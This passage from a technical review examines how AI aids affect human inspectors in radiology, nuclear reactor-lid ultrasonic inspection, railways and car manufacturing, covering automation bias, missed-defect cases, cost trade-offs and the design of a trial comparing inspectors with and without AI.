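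AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* covers a 2026 study by Jiyoung Song and others in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with AI suggestions. Better-written rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but raised the odds of accepting wrong ones by a factor of 1.71. A reader who would otherwise accept 40% of wrong suggestions would then accept 53%. In one case, four of five readers accepted a wrong tumor type with a persuasive rationale. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

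The study also compared suggestions from two sources. GPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions, was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o, working from the images, was right in 27%. Both the models and the inputs differed, so the gap does not reflect only how badly GPT-4o read the images.

Sánchez calls it plausible that fluent text increases automation bias but notes that the reviewed studies did not test this directly. Kayser and colleagues tested it directly for one kind of text, and their comparison supports the concern.

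### Working inspectors

A search found no trial in which working industrial inspectors looked for defects with and without a VLM. The nearest case is *Language-in-the-Loop Culvert Inspection on the Erie Canal* (Turkar, Dighe and Dantu, 2025), in which a four-legged robot entered a drainage pipe in New York State. The pipe is 66 metres long and 1.2 metres wide, and human inspectors can enter it only at some risk. GPT-5 picked out suspicious regions in a forward view, and a second camera took close-ups of them.

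Canal staff agreed with 61.4% of the regions that the model first proposed and with 80% of its assessments after the close-ups. Taking a closer picture is a practical way to deal with the loss of small details. But these figures cover only what the model proposed, so they don't show how many defects it missed. The staff also rated its output without using it to inspect anything.

In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (Campos, Marques and Nakamura, 2025), four experts and two AI models separately looked for usability problems in the same software. Combining all their findings gave the best coverage, although the AI models reported more false problems. Pooling separate findings does not test assistance either, because in practice an inspector would have to decide which of the AI models' findings to accept.

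### Text that only repeats a detector's result

Like the wind turbine researchers, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) do not let the language model interpret the image. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, a conventional classifier identifies defects on steel surfaces, and the language model writes a report from the classifier's result alone. Software then compares the report with the result and substitutes a standard report if they disagree. All 100 test reports passed this check.

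The report still repeats the classifier's mistakes. The classifier was right on 99.3% of clean images, 87.8% of images the researchers degraded slightly, and fewer than 40% of those they degraded more. The system also assigns severity by defect type, so it rates every scratch as minor, however deep. If the classifier is confident, the system recommends accepting the part.

### Do hallucinations make the inspector worse?

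When a VLM is wrong about an item, people usually do worse with it than without it. This has been measured directly in game testers, who lost 6 points when the description was wrong and 21 when the verdict was wrong too. There is also direct evidence that persuasive text makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. For industrial inspectors, the effect is a well-supported inference, since Bertović's trainees and the chocolate inspectors also followed wrong aids that contained no sentences.

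When a VLM misses a defect, it may do more harm than a conventional aid, because it may write that there is no defect rather than just leave the place unmarked. In the formula for the aided detection rate D, this could lower h0, the chance that an inspector reports a defect the AI missed, more than a missing mark would. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The AI's errors reduced its average benefit in the game experiment but did not eliminate it. Participants scored 62.7% on average, and would have scored about 68% if they had done as well on every screenshot as they did where the AI was right. The errors therefore reduced a possible gain of 27 points by about 5.

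Participants still did much better with the AI than without it. If they kept responding in the same way, the AI would have to get both the description and the verdict wrong on about 56% of screenshots before they did as badly as they did without it. The draft-report studies also found no overall loss of accuracy. The requirements experiment did find a loss, but it involved text and did not link the loss to wrong answers.

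We can only infer whether a VLM would help industrial inspectors on average, and the game result may be too optimistic. The game's scoring did not deduct points for false reports on screens that had faults, and about 90% of screens had faults. In a plant, nearly every item is sound. Suppose one roof bolt in 100 is missing and a VLM reports sound bolts as missing as often as the average model that Perrault and colleagues tested. Even if it caught every missing bolt, only 3% of its warnings would be right, or about 5% at the best model's false-report rate.

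## AI-assisted inspection in service

Some inspectors already rely on AI at work, though they use detectors trained on one kind of scan, not VLMs. The testing company Dekra has used AI on ultrasonic scans of hollow axles since 2019, and its inspectors look only at the places the AI marks, according to *Tekoäly helpottaa laatutason tarkastuksia*, a Finnish talk on AI in inspection (Virkkunen, 2025). The best-documented case is reactor lid inspection, where analysts read miles of nearly featureless data under time pressure.

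### Trials at American reactors

EPRI and Trueflaw began with a model for these lids in 2020. A 2022 EPRI technical brief describes the training data, which came from scans of retired lids, new lids and practice blocks. Every flaw in those scans ran along the tube, so the developers had to add virtual flaws running around it.

The first field trial was in early 2022 at an American plant whose lid had 78 tubes. The plant's usual inspection vendor analyzed all the data in its usual way. A separate team from EPRI and its contractor analyzed the same data with the AI, and the two teams communicated only under the direction of the utility's staff.

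Before the new scans were ready, the EPRI team practiced on data from the plant's previous outage, a planned shutdown for maintenance. The model flagged about 5% of the data, and the analysis took four hours instead of an estimated three days. A harmless feature at the ends of the tubes had set off many of the flags. The team retrained the model on site with three of the old files, which cut the flag rate to 2%.

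On the new scans, the model again flagged about 2% of the data, so the team had 463 feet to read instead of 4.4 miles. They needed about four minutes per tube, or roughly five hours for the lid, and reached the same results as the vendor. About 56% of the flags came from weld echoes or mechanical marks that an analyst should look at anyway, and about 13% had no visible cause.

EPRI also ran the model on three other sets of data:

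| Data | Share flagged | Flawed regions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A new lid before service, 65 tubes | Under 1% | Not applicable |
| Field trial, 78 tubes | 5%, then 2% after retraining | Same results as the vendor |
| Old scans from a plant whose analysts had missed or misread flaws | 13% | All |
| Practice blocks for a mock qualification | 13 to 59% | All |

The practice blocks had high flag rates because they contained many flaws. The high rates make the perfect score on these blocks a little less impressive, since someone who marked 59% of a block at random would cover more than half of its flaws.

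The second lid trial, in 2023, took place at another utility's plant, built by a different manufacturer. EPRI also tried a model for dissimilar metal welds in the field that year. According to its slides (EPRI, 2024), it then saw a need for more realistic training data and began scanning factory-made welds from cancelled reactors. Success on one component is therefore weak evidence of success on another. An early version of the weld model missed three flaws in the laboratory tests by Elen and colleagues.

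### Qualification at Ringhals

Swedish rules, which the utility Vattenfall quotes in *PBM 2*, require plants to inspect their most important components with systems proven to detect flaws reliably. Vattenfall wanted to go further than the American trials and let the AI screen all the data at its Ringhals plant before analysts saw any. Leif Esp, who worked on the project for EPRI, told EPRI Journal that this seemed "kind of an aggressive first step".

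The Swedish qualification had an open part, in which inspectors practiced on blocks they could study beforehand, and a blind part. Ringhals had no blocks of its own, so EPRI shipped American ones to Sweden, where the qualification body reviewed and approved them. In the blind part, the AI had to flag every known flaw before the analysts could look at the data, and it did. The analysts then received the flagged areas and access to the rest of the data, and all of them passed.

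EPRI had proposed a similar procedure in its 2022 brief. If the analysts look only at the regions the model flags, a single flaw it misses is enough to fail the whole procedure.

After qualification, EPRI froze the model so that it always gives the same output for the same data. ENIQ also requires this, because a model that kept learning would no longer be the one that passed. The drawback is that any change to a qualified model, including retraining, requires a new qualification. At the American plant in 2022, retraining on three local files removed more than half of the flags. According to EPRI Journal's *Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (2026), working out how to requalify a changed algorithm is now a priority.

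A frozen model can still get worse if the data change, for instance because a vendor switches probes. ENIQ advises plants to watch the rate of false calls, because sound metal is so much more common than flaws that trouble should show up there first. EPRI's old scans, most of which came from a scanning setup that was rare in the training data, fit this advice. The flag rate rose to 13% while the model still flagged every flawed region. But a model can also fail without raising the false-call rate. The network that Elen and colleagues trained on saw cuts missed every fatigue crack in one pipe without making a single false call.

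### From reading everything to relying on the AI

Trueflaw's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025) announced the first use in early June 2025. The Swedish Qualification Centre had issued the qualification, and Wesdyne carried out the inspection.

The analysts did not trust the model at first and read all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing. At the next outage, Ringhals relied on the AI from the start, and Esp says the examination took less time overall.

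By August 2026 the qualification covered reactors 3 and 4 at Ringhals. At three American plants, utility staff were using the tool to check their vendor's work. This use needs no qualification because it doesn't replace the required reading.

EPRI argues that the tool is useful because flaws are rare and analysts lose concentration. EPRI Journal quotes Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio of EPRI as saying that it matters whether analysts are at the start or the end of a shift. He wants the AI to do the monotonous work and leave the difficult judgments to people. Vattenfall wanted a shorter outage. The Swedish Qualification Centre accepted the method based on the blind test.

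These reasons are sensible, but EPRI is not a neutral source. It developed the model with Trueflaw, which sells the product, supplied the test blocks, and publishes the magazine with the fullest account of Ringhals. The Swedish body's independent approval carries more weight, though it relied on the blocks EPRI supplied. The model had also trained on practice blocks, so blind blocks made in the same way may have resembled its training data more than a real lid would.

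### What Ringhals can and cannot show

The evidence that AI assistance speeds up review is strong. EPRI (2025) reports that it cut review time in one field trial from four days to about four hours. Some of EPRI's accounts give the four days as an estimate, but AI-assisted review would still be faster even if that estimate were far off.

There is good evidence that the AI detects flaws in the test blocks, but little evidence on detection beyond that. EPRI Journal doesn't report how many flaws were in the blind test. If there were 10, a perfect score would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%. Raising that lower bound to the 90% that NASA's test requires would take a perfect score on 29 flaws.

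No pass rate is available for the Ringhals analysts without AI, so we cannot tell whether the AI helped them pass. Pass rates elsewhere vary widely. In slides on power-plant piping, EPRI (2026) reports that 47% passed a well-controlled laboratory test on welds, while the reactor company Framatome reports that all its analysts passed an American qualification for reactor core barrels. The AI made a large difference if only 47% of the Ringhals analysts would have passed without it, but none that the test could detect if all of them would have.

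Because the AI had to flag every flaw first, the test measured only how well analysts handle flagged flaws. In the formula for the aided detection rate, D = s·h1 + (1 − s)·h0, the AI's share s was exactly 1 on these blocks, so D = h1. The test could not measure h0, the chance that analysts find a flaw the AI has missed. Access to the whole dataset was supposed to protect against that case, but nobody tested whether it does.

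The analysts' growing confidence in the field is also weak evidence. An AI that misses one crack in ten would still have an 81% chance of flagging both cracks in two lids that contain one each. If the lids contain no cracks, as often happens, a program that flagged nothing would agree with the analysts perfectly. At one crack per lid, reaching NASA's 29 detections without a miss would take 29 lids.

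Having analysts read all the data during the first outage was still worthwhile because it could have exposed a model that failed badly on local data, but this arrangement saved the least time. Most of the time savings come when analysts stop reading the 97% of the data that the AI doesn't flag, and the plant then loses its check on the AI. Earlier experiments suggest that people check an aid less as it keeps being right, so access to the unflagged data may become a weaker safeguard each year.

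### Railway track

Unlike reactors, railways allow people and machines to inspect the same line repeatedly. Most of the machines are vehicles that measure track geometry, such as the distance between the rails. They aren't AI in the sense of the reactor model, but the question of what an automated system adds to a person is the same.

*Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (US Federal Railroad Administration, 2017) tested visual inspection and an automated geometry system on two railroads. On each railroad, four inspectors looked at the track from a truck that can drive on rails, and four other participants used the automated system. The researchers verified on the ground where the track had deteriorated or might soon do so.

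Overall, neither method was better at telling bad track from good. Inspectors did better on the broad category of track that needed maintenance, and the geometry system did better on geometry faults serious enough to threaten safety. Both missed many defects because both were strongly biased towards not reporting a defect. The researchers suggest that this bias arose because defects were rare and railroads may discourage false alarms. If so, better sensors would solve only part of the problem.

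The study didn't test the two together. Later pilot programs did combine them, and Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety*, testimony from a free-market policy group, cites the numbers of defects that human inspectors reported:

| Defects found by visual inspectors | Before the pilots | During the pilots, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Track geometry | 422 | 238 |
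| Other defects | 10,645 | 14,831 |

The group interprets this as a sign that machines and people complement each other, and it may be right. With machines measuring geometry, inspectors may have had more attention for broken or worn parts, and railroads may have repaired the geometry faults before anyone could see them. But inspectors could also have stopped looking for faults they expected the machine to catch, and they could have found more of the other defects because the track got worse or because they spent longer on it. Without the true number of defects in each period, the counts are consistent with all of these explanations.

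The automated systems also cannot detect some defects, and trusting them more would not change that. Between 60% and 80% of the other defects were in turnouts and special trackwork, which the systems couldn't inspect. According to Railway Age's *FRA to Congress*, the regulator told Congress that visual inspections were still necessary because no combination of available technologies could detect every type of defect covered by its rules.

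### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026, news stories reported that Ford had brought back experienced people after AI fell short on quality control. Charles Poon, a vice president of engineering, admitted that the company had "mistakenly" expected AI and design requirements to produce a high-quality product. Many readers took this to mean that human inspectors had replaced AI ones.

*Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the veteran engineers run weekly design reviews, train younger staff and reprogram AI tools. They look for weak points before a design reaches the factory. Ford said in a statement printed in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* (Rosenholtz) that it filled some of the posts by promotion. Ford also kept its inspection AI, which uses more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants to check hoses and electrical connections,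 among other things, and alerts the operator to a problem before the part moves on.

The assessment of one of the articles in OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, found no sign that the AI systems had malfunctioned or caused harm, although the entry is titled as though they had.

Ford's results don't show whether the cameras improve detection either. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, but it had reorganized its engineering departments and hired the veterans as well as installing the cameras, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The millions of inspections the cameras perform measure activity. To judge the cameras, Ford would need to know how many loose connections they missed and how many the operators would have caught without them.

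### Defects that leave no record

Field data almost always have this gap because plants rarely verify items that nobody has flagged. Suppose a company inspects 100,000 items with an AI that flags 3% of them, and 100 of the items are defective.

| | Defective | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 85 | 2,915 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 96,985 |

Inspectors check the items the AI flagged and confirm all 85 defects among them. The company's records contain only these defects, so the AI's detection rate appears to be 100%. The true rate is 85%, because the AI missed another 15 defects. The records do include every false alarm, so an honest company will tend to know precisely how many false alarms its AI raises but very little about how many defects it misses.

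Comparing the number of defects found before and after inspectors started using AI is a weak test of whether the AI helps. If inspectors found 70 defects one year without AI and 85 the next year with it, the rise is only about 1.2 times the standard deviation expected from chance, and the company can't be sure that there were as many defects to find in the first year as in the second.

Having the inspector and the AI examine the same items separately, as EPRI did in 2022, gives a little more information. If the inspector finds 70 defects, the AI finds 85, and 60 of these are the same, the estimated total is 70 × 85 / 60, or about 99. Together they find 95, so about four remain. This assumes that they miss defects independently. If faint defects are hard for both, the overlap might be 68 instead. The estimate would then be 88, only one more than the 87 found, although 13 of the 100 actual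 defects would remain unfound. Two readers who agree completely, like the vendor and the AI in 2022, may both be excellent or may share the same weakness.

### Ways to find the misses

Seeded defects let a plant measure detection because it knows where they are. A reactor operator could insert ten virtual flaws into the data from each lid. After three outages without a miss, it would have better evidence of a 90% detection rate than decades of real cracks are likely to provide. To learn what analysts do when the AI fails, the operator would have to hide the AI's marks on some of the flaws. Someone also has to remove the virtual flaws from the record before anyone repairs a sound tube. Seeding can't test whether the probe reached the metal, and earlier trials suggest that artificial flaws are easier to find than natural ones.

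Another method is to re-inspect a random sample of unflagged items in full, with inspectors who don't know what the AI reported. This can be expensive when defects are rare. In the example above, a sample of 1,000 unflagged items would have only a 14% chance of containing at least one of the 15 missed defects, and the company would need to sample about 17,600 for a 95% chance. Sampling more heavily among items that the AI scored just below its threshold would be more efficient, though it would overlook defects that the AI scored very low. Regulators can do some of this work. FRA's *Track Inspection Time Study* used four years of findings by federal inspectors to identify which defects the railroads' own inspectors tended to miss.

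Cutting up a part is the most certain way to learn whether it has a defect. Virginia's researchers drilled cores from a bridge deck, and a plant that retires a reactor lid could section some of the tubes that the AI had passed. The lids available may not be typical, since plants tend to retire the ones that gave trouble. Factories have more parts to take apart. According to Guessing Headlights' *Ford Is Tearing Down Engines Every Day*, Ford used to take an engine apart about every three months and now does so daily. Comparing the defects its engineers find inside with those the cameras flagged would show some of the cameras' misses.

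The last source of evidence is defects exposed by a leak or fracture, because engineers can go back to the old scans and see whether the defect was visible. The scans from the plant whose analysts repeatedly missed or misread flaws came from such a history, and the model flagged every flawed region in each of those inspections. This is the best sign so far that the model could have caught real flaws that people overlooked, although someone would still have had to judge the flagged signals correctly, which analysts at Palisades failed to do.

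Such cases also favor the AI because they include only flaws that people missed. A fair comparison would add flaws that people found, some of which the AI might have missed. Plants that now rely on AI will eventually produce the opposite kind of case, in which the AI failed to flag a growing crack. To learn from it, they will need to have kept the complete scans, the AI's flags and the exact version of the model, possibly for more than a decade.

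## What missed defects and false calls cost

The cost of a missed defect depends on what happens before someone finds it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigated cases at two nuclear plants where examiners had missed or misread cracks that were visible in the recorded data.

### Shearon Harris and Palisades

In spring 2012, two qualified analysts from AREVA read the ultrasonic data from the reactor lid at Shearon Harris in North Carolina. They found flaws in four tubes, which the plant repaired. A year later, the plant asked EPRI to review the same data before the next outage, and EPRI found a flaw in a fifth tube. The plant was running at 98% power and had to shut down, according to Duke Energy's *Licensee Event Report 2013-001-00* (2013). The repair was complete about 16 days after the discovery. The flaw reached about a quarter of the way through the tube wall and had not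 leaked.

According to NRC's *Shearon Harris Nuclear Plant* (2013), seven senior examiners confirmed that the flaw was visible in the 2012 data and that a qualified examiner should have found it. The owner's investigation pointed to working conditions. The two analysts had worked 24 and 17 days without a day off, in a cramped and noisy space. The contract did not require them to read the data independently, and they gave inconsistent accounts of whether they had.

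Fatigue may well have contributed, but the analysts told investigators that these conditions were typical of other outages. If so, analysts also found flaws under the same conditions, including the other four at Shearon Harris.

The owner had four teams separately read the data from the next examination, and planned to limit analysts' working hours. NRC's *Harris Special Inspection* (2013) reports that the plant would now examine the lid at every refueling outage. The NRC saw no general problem with how the industry qualifies examiners, because examiners had found the vast majority of indications under the existing rules. This reasoning is weak, because nobody knows how many flaws are still undiscovered.

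At Palisades in Michigan, a visual check in November 2018 found dried boric acid around one tube, a sign of leaking coolant. The contractor Framatome, formerly AREVA, had just examined that tube with ultrasound and reported no flaw. NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant, Unit 1—Integrated Inspection Report 05000255/2019002* (2019) reports that Framatome looked again after a question from NRC inspectors and found a 1.4-inch crack through the tube wall. Further checks found cracks in two more tubes, and the plant repaired all three before restarting.

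The NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Vendor Inspection Report of Framatome Inc., No. 99901300/2019-201* (2019) explains that analysts mistook the crack signal for weld shrinkage, because welding had distorted these thin-walled tubes. They compared each scan only with the one from the previous outage, about 18 months earlier, and the crack grew too little in that time to stand out. Comparing it with data from three outages back would have made the growth obvious. Framatome's training after the earlier miss at Shearon Harris may also have contributed, because it concentrated on cracks that start on the outside of the tube, and these started on the inside.

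Software can easily compare every signal with every earlier scan, which is tedious for people, so an aid that did this might have helped at Palisades.

### A fan blade over Denver

On February 20, 2021, a fan blade broke off in an engine of United Airlines flight 328, minutes after takeoff from Denver. The engine caught fire, and falling parts damaged a house and a vehicle. The Boeing 777 landed safely, and none of the 239 people aboard was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the failure to a fatigue crack inside the hollow blade.

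The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes the blade's last inspection, in 2016. The manufacturer, Pratt & Whitney, vibrated the blade so that the two sides of any crack would rub together and heat up, and filmed it with a thermal camera. Software identified two weak indications close to where the crack that later broke the blade started. The inspector attributed them to camera noise or loose grit. The procedure called for a second scan or a team review, but the NTSB found no record of either.

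Two years later, a blade of the same type broke on another United flight. According to NTSB's *Aviation Incident Final Report* (2021), inspectors in 2010 had seen an indication where the crack was, and in 2015 a larger one, and had attributed both to paint. Pratt & Whitney's two inspectors had each received about 40 hours of on-the-job training. They had missed a formal course because the company wanted them to clear a backlog of blades.

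Pratt & Whitney then reviewed its images of all 9,606 blades it had inspected, including the one that later broke near Denver. The reviewers accepted the 2016 interpretation, and the blade stayed in service. The software's marks were probably correct. If so, both the inspector and the reviewers rejected a correct warning, which is called disuse.

### How a miss becomes a failure

Whether a missed crack causes a failure depends on how fast it grows, how often inspectors look, and how likely they are to find it at each size. The broken surface of the Denver blade showed that the crack had taken about 3,150 cycles (roughly, flights) to grow from 0.063 to 0.199 inches (1.6 to 5.1 mm) deep. At the time, the blades needed an inspection only every 6,500 cycles.

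If inspections fall at random points in a crack's growth, a crack that grows this fast has about a 48% chance of being inspected while it is in this size range. Even a perfectly accurate AI aid can't help with the other 52% of such cracks. The NTSB blamed both the inspection and the long interval between inspections. The manufacturer's inspectors now check the blades with thermal imaging every 1,000 cycles and with ultrasound every 275 cycles.

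With several inspections, the chance that a crack escapes them all is the product of the chances of missing it each time:

chance undetected = (1 − POD(a₁)) × (1 − POD(a₂)) × … × (1 − POD(aₙ))

Here a₁ to aₙ are the crack's sizes at successive inspections. The table follows a crack like the one near Denver through inspections every 1,000 cycles, assuming its depth grows by a constant percentage per cycle. The detection rates come from the invented probability-of-detection curve used earlier, with an a50 of 2 mm and a slope of 4.

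| Cycles after reaching 1.6 mm | Depth | Chance of detection | Chance still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 mm | 29% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 mm | 64% | 26% |
| 2,000 | 3.3 mm | 88% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 4.8 mm | 97% | 0.1% |

An aid that adds 0.8 to the log-odds of detection would cut a defect's chance of escaping the first three inspections from 3.0% to 0.6%. Inspecting every 500 cycles without the aid would cut that chance to 0.3% over the same period. A company deciding whether to buy an AI aid should therefore also consider the cost of more frequent inspections.

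### Missing the same flaw every time

This multiplication works only if each inspection is an independent chance to find the crack. *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) counts eight examinations at Palisades that missed the crack between 2007 and 2018, although the NRC's plant inspection report counts seven. If each examination had had an independent 70% chance of finding it, the probability of eight straight misses would have been about one in 15,000. The misses were not independent, because each analysis carried over the interpretation from the previous outage.

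The next table shows how much this matters. In both columns, inspectors detect 70% of flaws on a first examination. In the middle column, every flaw has a 70% chance of detection at each examination. In the right-hand column, one flaw in five is of a kind that inspectors usually misread and has only a 10% chance of detection each time, while the others have an 85% chance. For simplicity, the figures are for flaws that do not grow.

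| Examinations | Undetected if all flaws are equally hard | Undetected if one in five is usually misread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 8.6% |

These situations look the same in a trial that gives each inspector one look at each flaw and reports the average. To distinguish them, the organizers would have to check whether different inspectors miss the same flaws.

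An AI could make repeated misses rarer or more common. If it recognizes the flaws that inspectors misread, and they believe it, the right-hand column improves a great deal. But a frozen model like the one at Ringhals may keep missing a kind of crack it never learned to recognize, even as the crack grows and its signal changes. A model's blind spots also affect every plant that uses it, unlike analysts' habits, which differ from plant to plant.

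Some defects are missed because of how the data were collected. Sanquist and colleagues describe an ultrasonic examination at the North Anna plant that missed five large flaws in one weld. Later modeling showed that the probes had sent sound into the metal at 30 degrees instead of the specified 40. A second inspector or an AI using the same probes would have had the same problem.

A different inspection method guards against shared misses better than another reader of the same scan does. At Palisades, ultrasound analysts misread a crack for years, and a visual check of the outside of the lid found it only after it had leaked. Pratt & Whitney's ultrasonic test can find blade cracks that are too small for thermal imaging to detect.

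### Adding up the costs

An aid that finds more defects but causes more false calls is worth using if the misses it prevents cost more than the false calls it adds. Suppose a company inspects N parts, of which n are defective. Its inspectors detect a share D of the defects and make false calls on a share f of the sound parts. The expected cost of their errors is

cost = n × (1 − D) × cost of a miss + (N − n) × f × cost of a false call

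In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 parts, 50 are defective and each false call costs $200. Unaided inspectors detect 70% of the defects and make false calls on 2% of the sound parts, while aided inspectors detect 80% and make false calls on 5%.

| | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Missed defects | 15 | 10 |
| False calls (on average) | 199 | 497.5 |
| Total if a miss costs $50,000 | $789,800 | $599,500 |
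| Total if a miss costs $5,000 | $114,800 | $149,500 |

The aid prevents five misses and adds 298.5 false calls, which cost $59,700. It breaks even when a miss costs $59,700 / 5, or about $11,900. If a miss costs $50,000, the aid saves $190,300, so the company could pay up to about $19 per part for it. If a miss costs $5,000, the aid raises the cost of errors by $34,700, but it would still be worth having if it saved more than about $3.50 of inspection time per part.

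The break-even point rises steeply as defects become rarer. With five defects in the 10,000 parts instead of 50, it is about $120,000, because the aid prevents a tenth as many misses and adds about the same number of false calls. It also rises in proportion to the cost of a false call, which can be far more than $200. For example, after ultrasound flagged 102 fan blades following the Denver failure, Pratt & Whitney cut up the 15 most likely to be cracked and confirmed cracks in nine.

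The cost of a miss depends on the chance that the defect causes a failure before a later inspection finds it. A 1% chance of a $5 million failure gives an expected cost of $50,000. If more frequent inspections reduce that chance to 0.1%, the cost of a miss falls to $5,000 and the aid in the example no longer pays for itself. The same aid could therefore be worth buying for parts that inspectors check every few years but not for parts they check every month.

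Finding a defect late costs money even when nothing fails. If analysts had found the fifth flaw at Shearon Harris in 2012, the plant could have repaired it along with the other four, while the reactor was already offline.

The example also compares the aid only with inspectors working as they do now. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, if unaided inspectors reported more doubtful signals, until they too made false calls on 5% of sound parts, they would detect about 82% of defects, slightly more than the aided inspectors' 80%. The company could therefore get the whole benefit without buying the aid, by telling its inspectors to report more doubtful signals.

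### Objections to the calculation

Some losses, especially deaths and injuries, are hard to price. The break-even point helps because a decision doesn't always need an exact price. In the example, a manager who thinks a miss costs between $30,000 and $3 million can adopt the aid without settling on a figure.

The average cost of misses doesn't show how likely a ruinous failure is. If each miss carries a 1% chance of a $5 million failure, the chance of at least one failure is 14% with 15 misses and 9.6% with 10. A company that could not survive such a failure should care more about these probabilities than about the average cost. For parts whose fracture could kill people, a required detection rate such as NASA's makes more sense than weighing misses against the cost of false calls.

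The formula also adds up costs that different parties pay. If a contractor inspects the 10,000 parts for a fixed fee and pays for checking its own false calls, the aid costs the contractor $59,700 and saves the owner $250,000 when a miss costs $50,000. The contractor then has good reason to refuse an aid that the owner should want. Conversely, a contractor would gain from a screening aid that saves reading time but misses more defects. The owner could correct these incentives by paying for the checks on false calls, or by testing the contractor with seeded flaws.

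A single price for a miss also treats all defects alike. Inspectors may have several more chances to find a small crack before it becomes dangerous, but no more chances to find a large one. Suppose 40 of the 50 defects are small and cost $5,000 each to miss, and 10 are large and cost $200,000 each. The aid raises the detection of small defects from 65% to 80% but lowers that of large ones from 90% to 80%, perhaps because inspectors search unmarked areas less carefully. Overall detection still rises from 70% to 80%.

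| | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Small defects missed | 14 | 8 |
| Large defects missed | 1 | 2 |
| Total cost, including false calls | $309,800 | $539,500 |

The unaided inspectors' misses cost $18,000 on average, which is above the break-even point of $11,900. An engineer who put that average into the simple formula would adopt the aid and lose about $230,000. The engineer would avoid this error by calculating the cost of misses separately for each range of defect sizes, using the aided and unaided probability-of-detection curves, and adding the results.

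Finally, the 80% detection rate may not last. Only about 7% of the aided inspectors' reports (40 of roughly 537) concern a real defect, compared with 15% when they work alone. So many false alarms could lead inspectors to dismiss the aid's correct marks too. If a miss costs $50,000 and the false-call rate stays at 5%, the aid stops paying for itself once detection falls below about 72%. But inspectors who discounted the aid would probably also make fewer false calls, which would offset some of the loss.

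In the fan-blade cases, inspectors had to dismiss indications caused by harmless grit and paint defects, but the cases don't show whether false alarms had this effect. They do show that inspectors might misjudge an aid because they lack feedback. When Pratt & Whitney's inspectors rejected a blade, it went to an engineer, and they never heard whether it had been cracked. The NTSB listed this lack of feedback among the factors that contributed to the 2018 failure.

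## Designing a trial of inspectors with and without AI

The cost calculations above require detection and false-call rates for the same inspectors with and without an aid. None of the studies described so far measured all of these for analysts who read weld scans, but researchers in aviation and medicine have developed most of the methods needed. The example trial below applies those methods to ultrasonic scans of pipe welds, with virtual flaws and an AI that marks suspected flaws from the start of the reading. Its numbers are illustrative except where the text names a source.

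Much of the plan follows a generic protocol for inspection experiments from *Reliability Assessment at Airline Inspection Facilities* (Spencer, Borgonovi and colleagues, 1993), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The protocol covers inspections with a yes-or-no result. The first steps are to define the system under test and state the goal, because nobody can judge the rest of the plan without them.

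### The claim and the inspectors

The claim here is that qualified analysts find more flaws between 1 and 10 mm deep with one particular version of the AI than without it, and that their false-call rate rises by no more than three percentage points. The three-point limit would come from what misses and false calls cost the plant. Before anyone reads a scan, the organizers write down the claim, the scoring rules, the statistical method and the result that would count as success, as the FDA asks makers of medical devices to do. They also freeze the AI, including the threshold above which it shows a mark.

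If inspectors can switch the aid off, the trial should still count the readings they make with it off as aided, because inspectors in a plant would also switch it off. In one experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, volunteers who could choose whether to see the computer's marks looked at them in only 34% of trials.

The trial needs about 20 analysts, as the sample-size calculation will show. The organizers should draw them at random from several companies. A random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one analyst from the weakest tenth of the profession, compared with 41% for a sample of five. Spencer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to workplaces, counting each facility as one data point however many inspectors it supplies. They calculate that a trial would have to visit 16 of 30 facilities to have a 90% chance of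 including one of the three most extreme. Paying the analysts would also help get results back, since the second virtual round robin was downloaded 23 times but produced only five results.

### The flaws and the clean data

In each condition, an analyst reads 240 short sections of weld, 60 with one flaw each and 180 with none. This matches the FAA protocol's minimum of 60 flaws and its ratio of about three clean sites to each flawed one. At two minutes per section, each condition takes eight hours. Dividing the weld into sections gives the false-call rate a clear denominator.

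Spencer and colleagues suggest spreading flaw sizes evenly between the smallest and largest of interest. They also consider it reasonable to spread them evenly on a logarithmic scale, as the example trial does, which puts more flaws at the small end. They want about 30 flaws in the range where detection climbs from 10% to 90%, which is 1.15 to 3.46 mm on the probability-of-detection curve used in the earlier examples. With 60 flaws spread evenly on the logarithmic scale from 1 to 10 mm, about 29 fall inside this range, and the average unaided inspector would find 69% of all 60.

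Inserting a virtual flaw into ultrasonic data can leave traces. In *Flaw Detection in Ultrasonic Data Using Deep Learning*, Virkkunen and Koskinen (2019) therefore also copied pieces of clean weld to other places, so that an insertion did not always mean a flaw. The trial should do the same with many of its clean sections. Virkkunen and Koskinen's data came from only three real cracks, which they considered too few to represent natural variation. The trial needs many more source cracks, none of which the AI's developers used for training.

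Some clean sections should contain echoes from weld geometry that confuse analysts. The organizers should also keep flaws that look like geometry, even if experts dispute them, because a trial with only obvious flaws could not reveal a mistake like the one at Palisades.

An independent custodian should hold the files so that neither the developers nor the people supervising the sessions know where the flaws are. The FAA protocol keeps this information from its monitors in case they give something away. It also calls for a full dress rehearsal and a record of conditions the organizers don't control, such as lighting and noise.

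Before the inspectors start, the organizers run the frozen AI on every section and score its marks by the same rules they will use for the inspectors. This measures how well the AI performs alone.

### Who reads what

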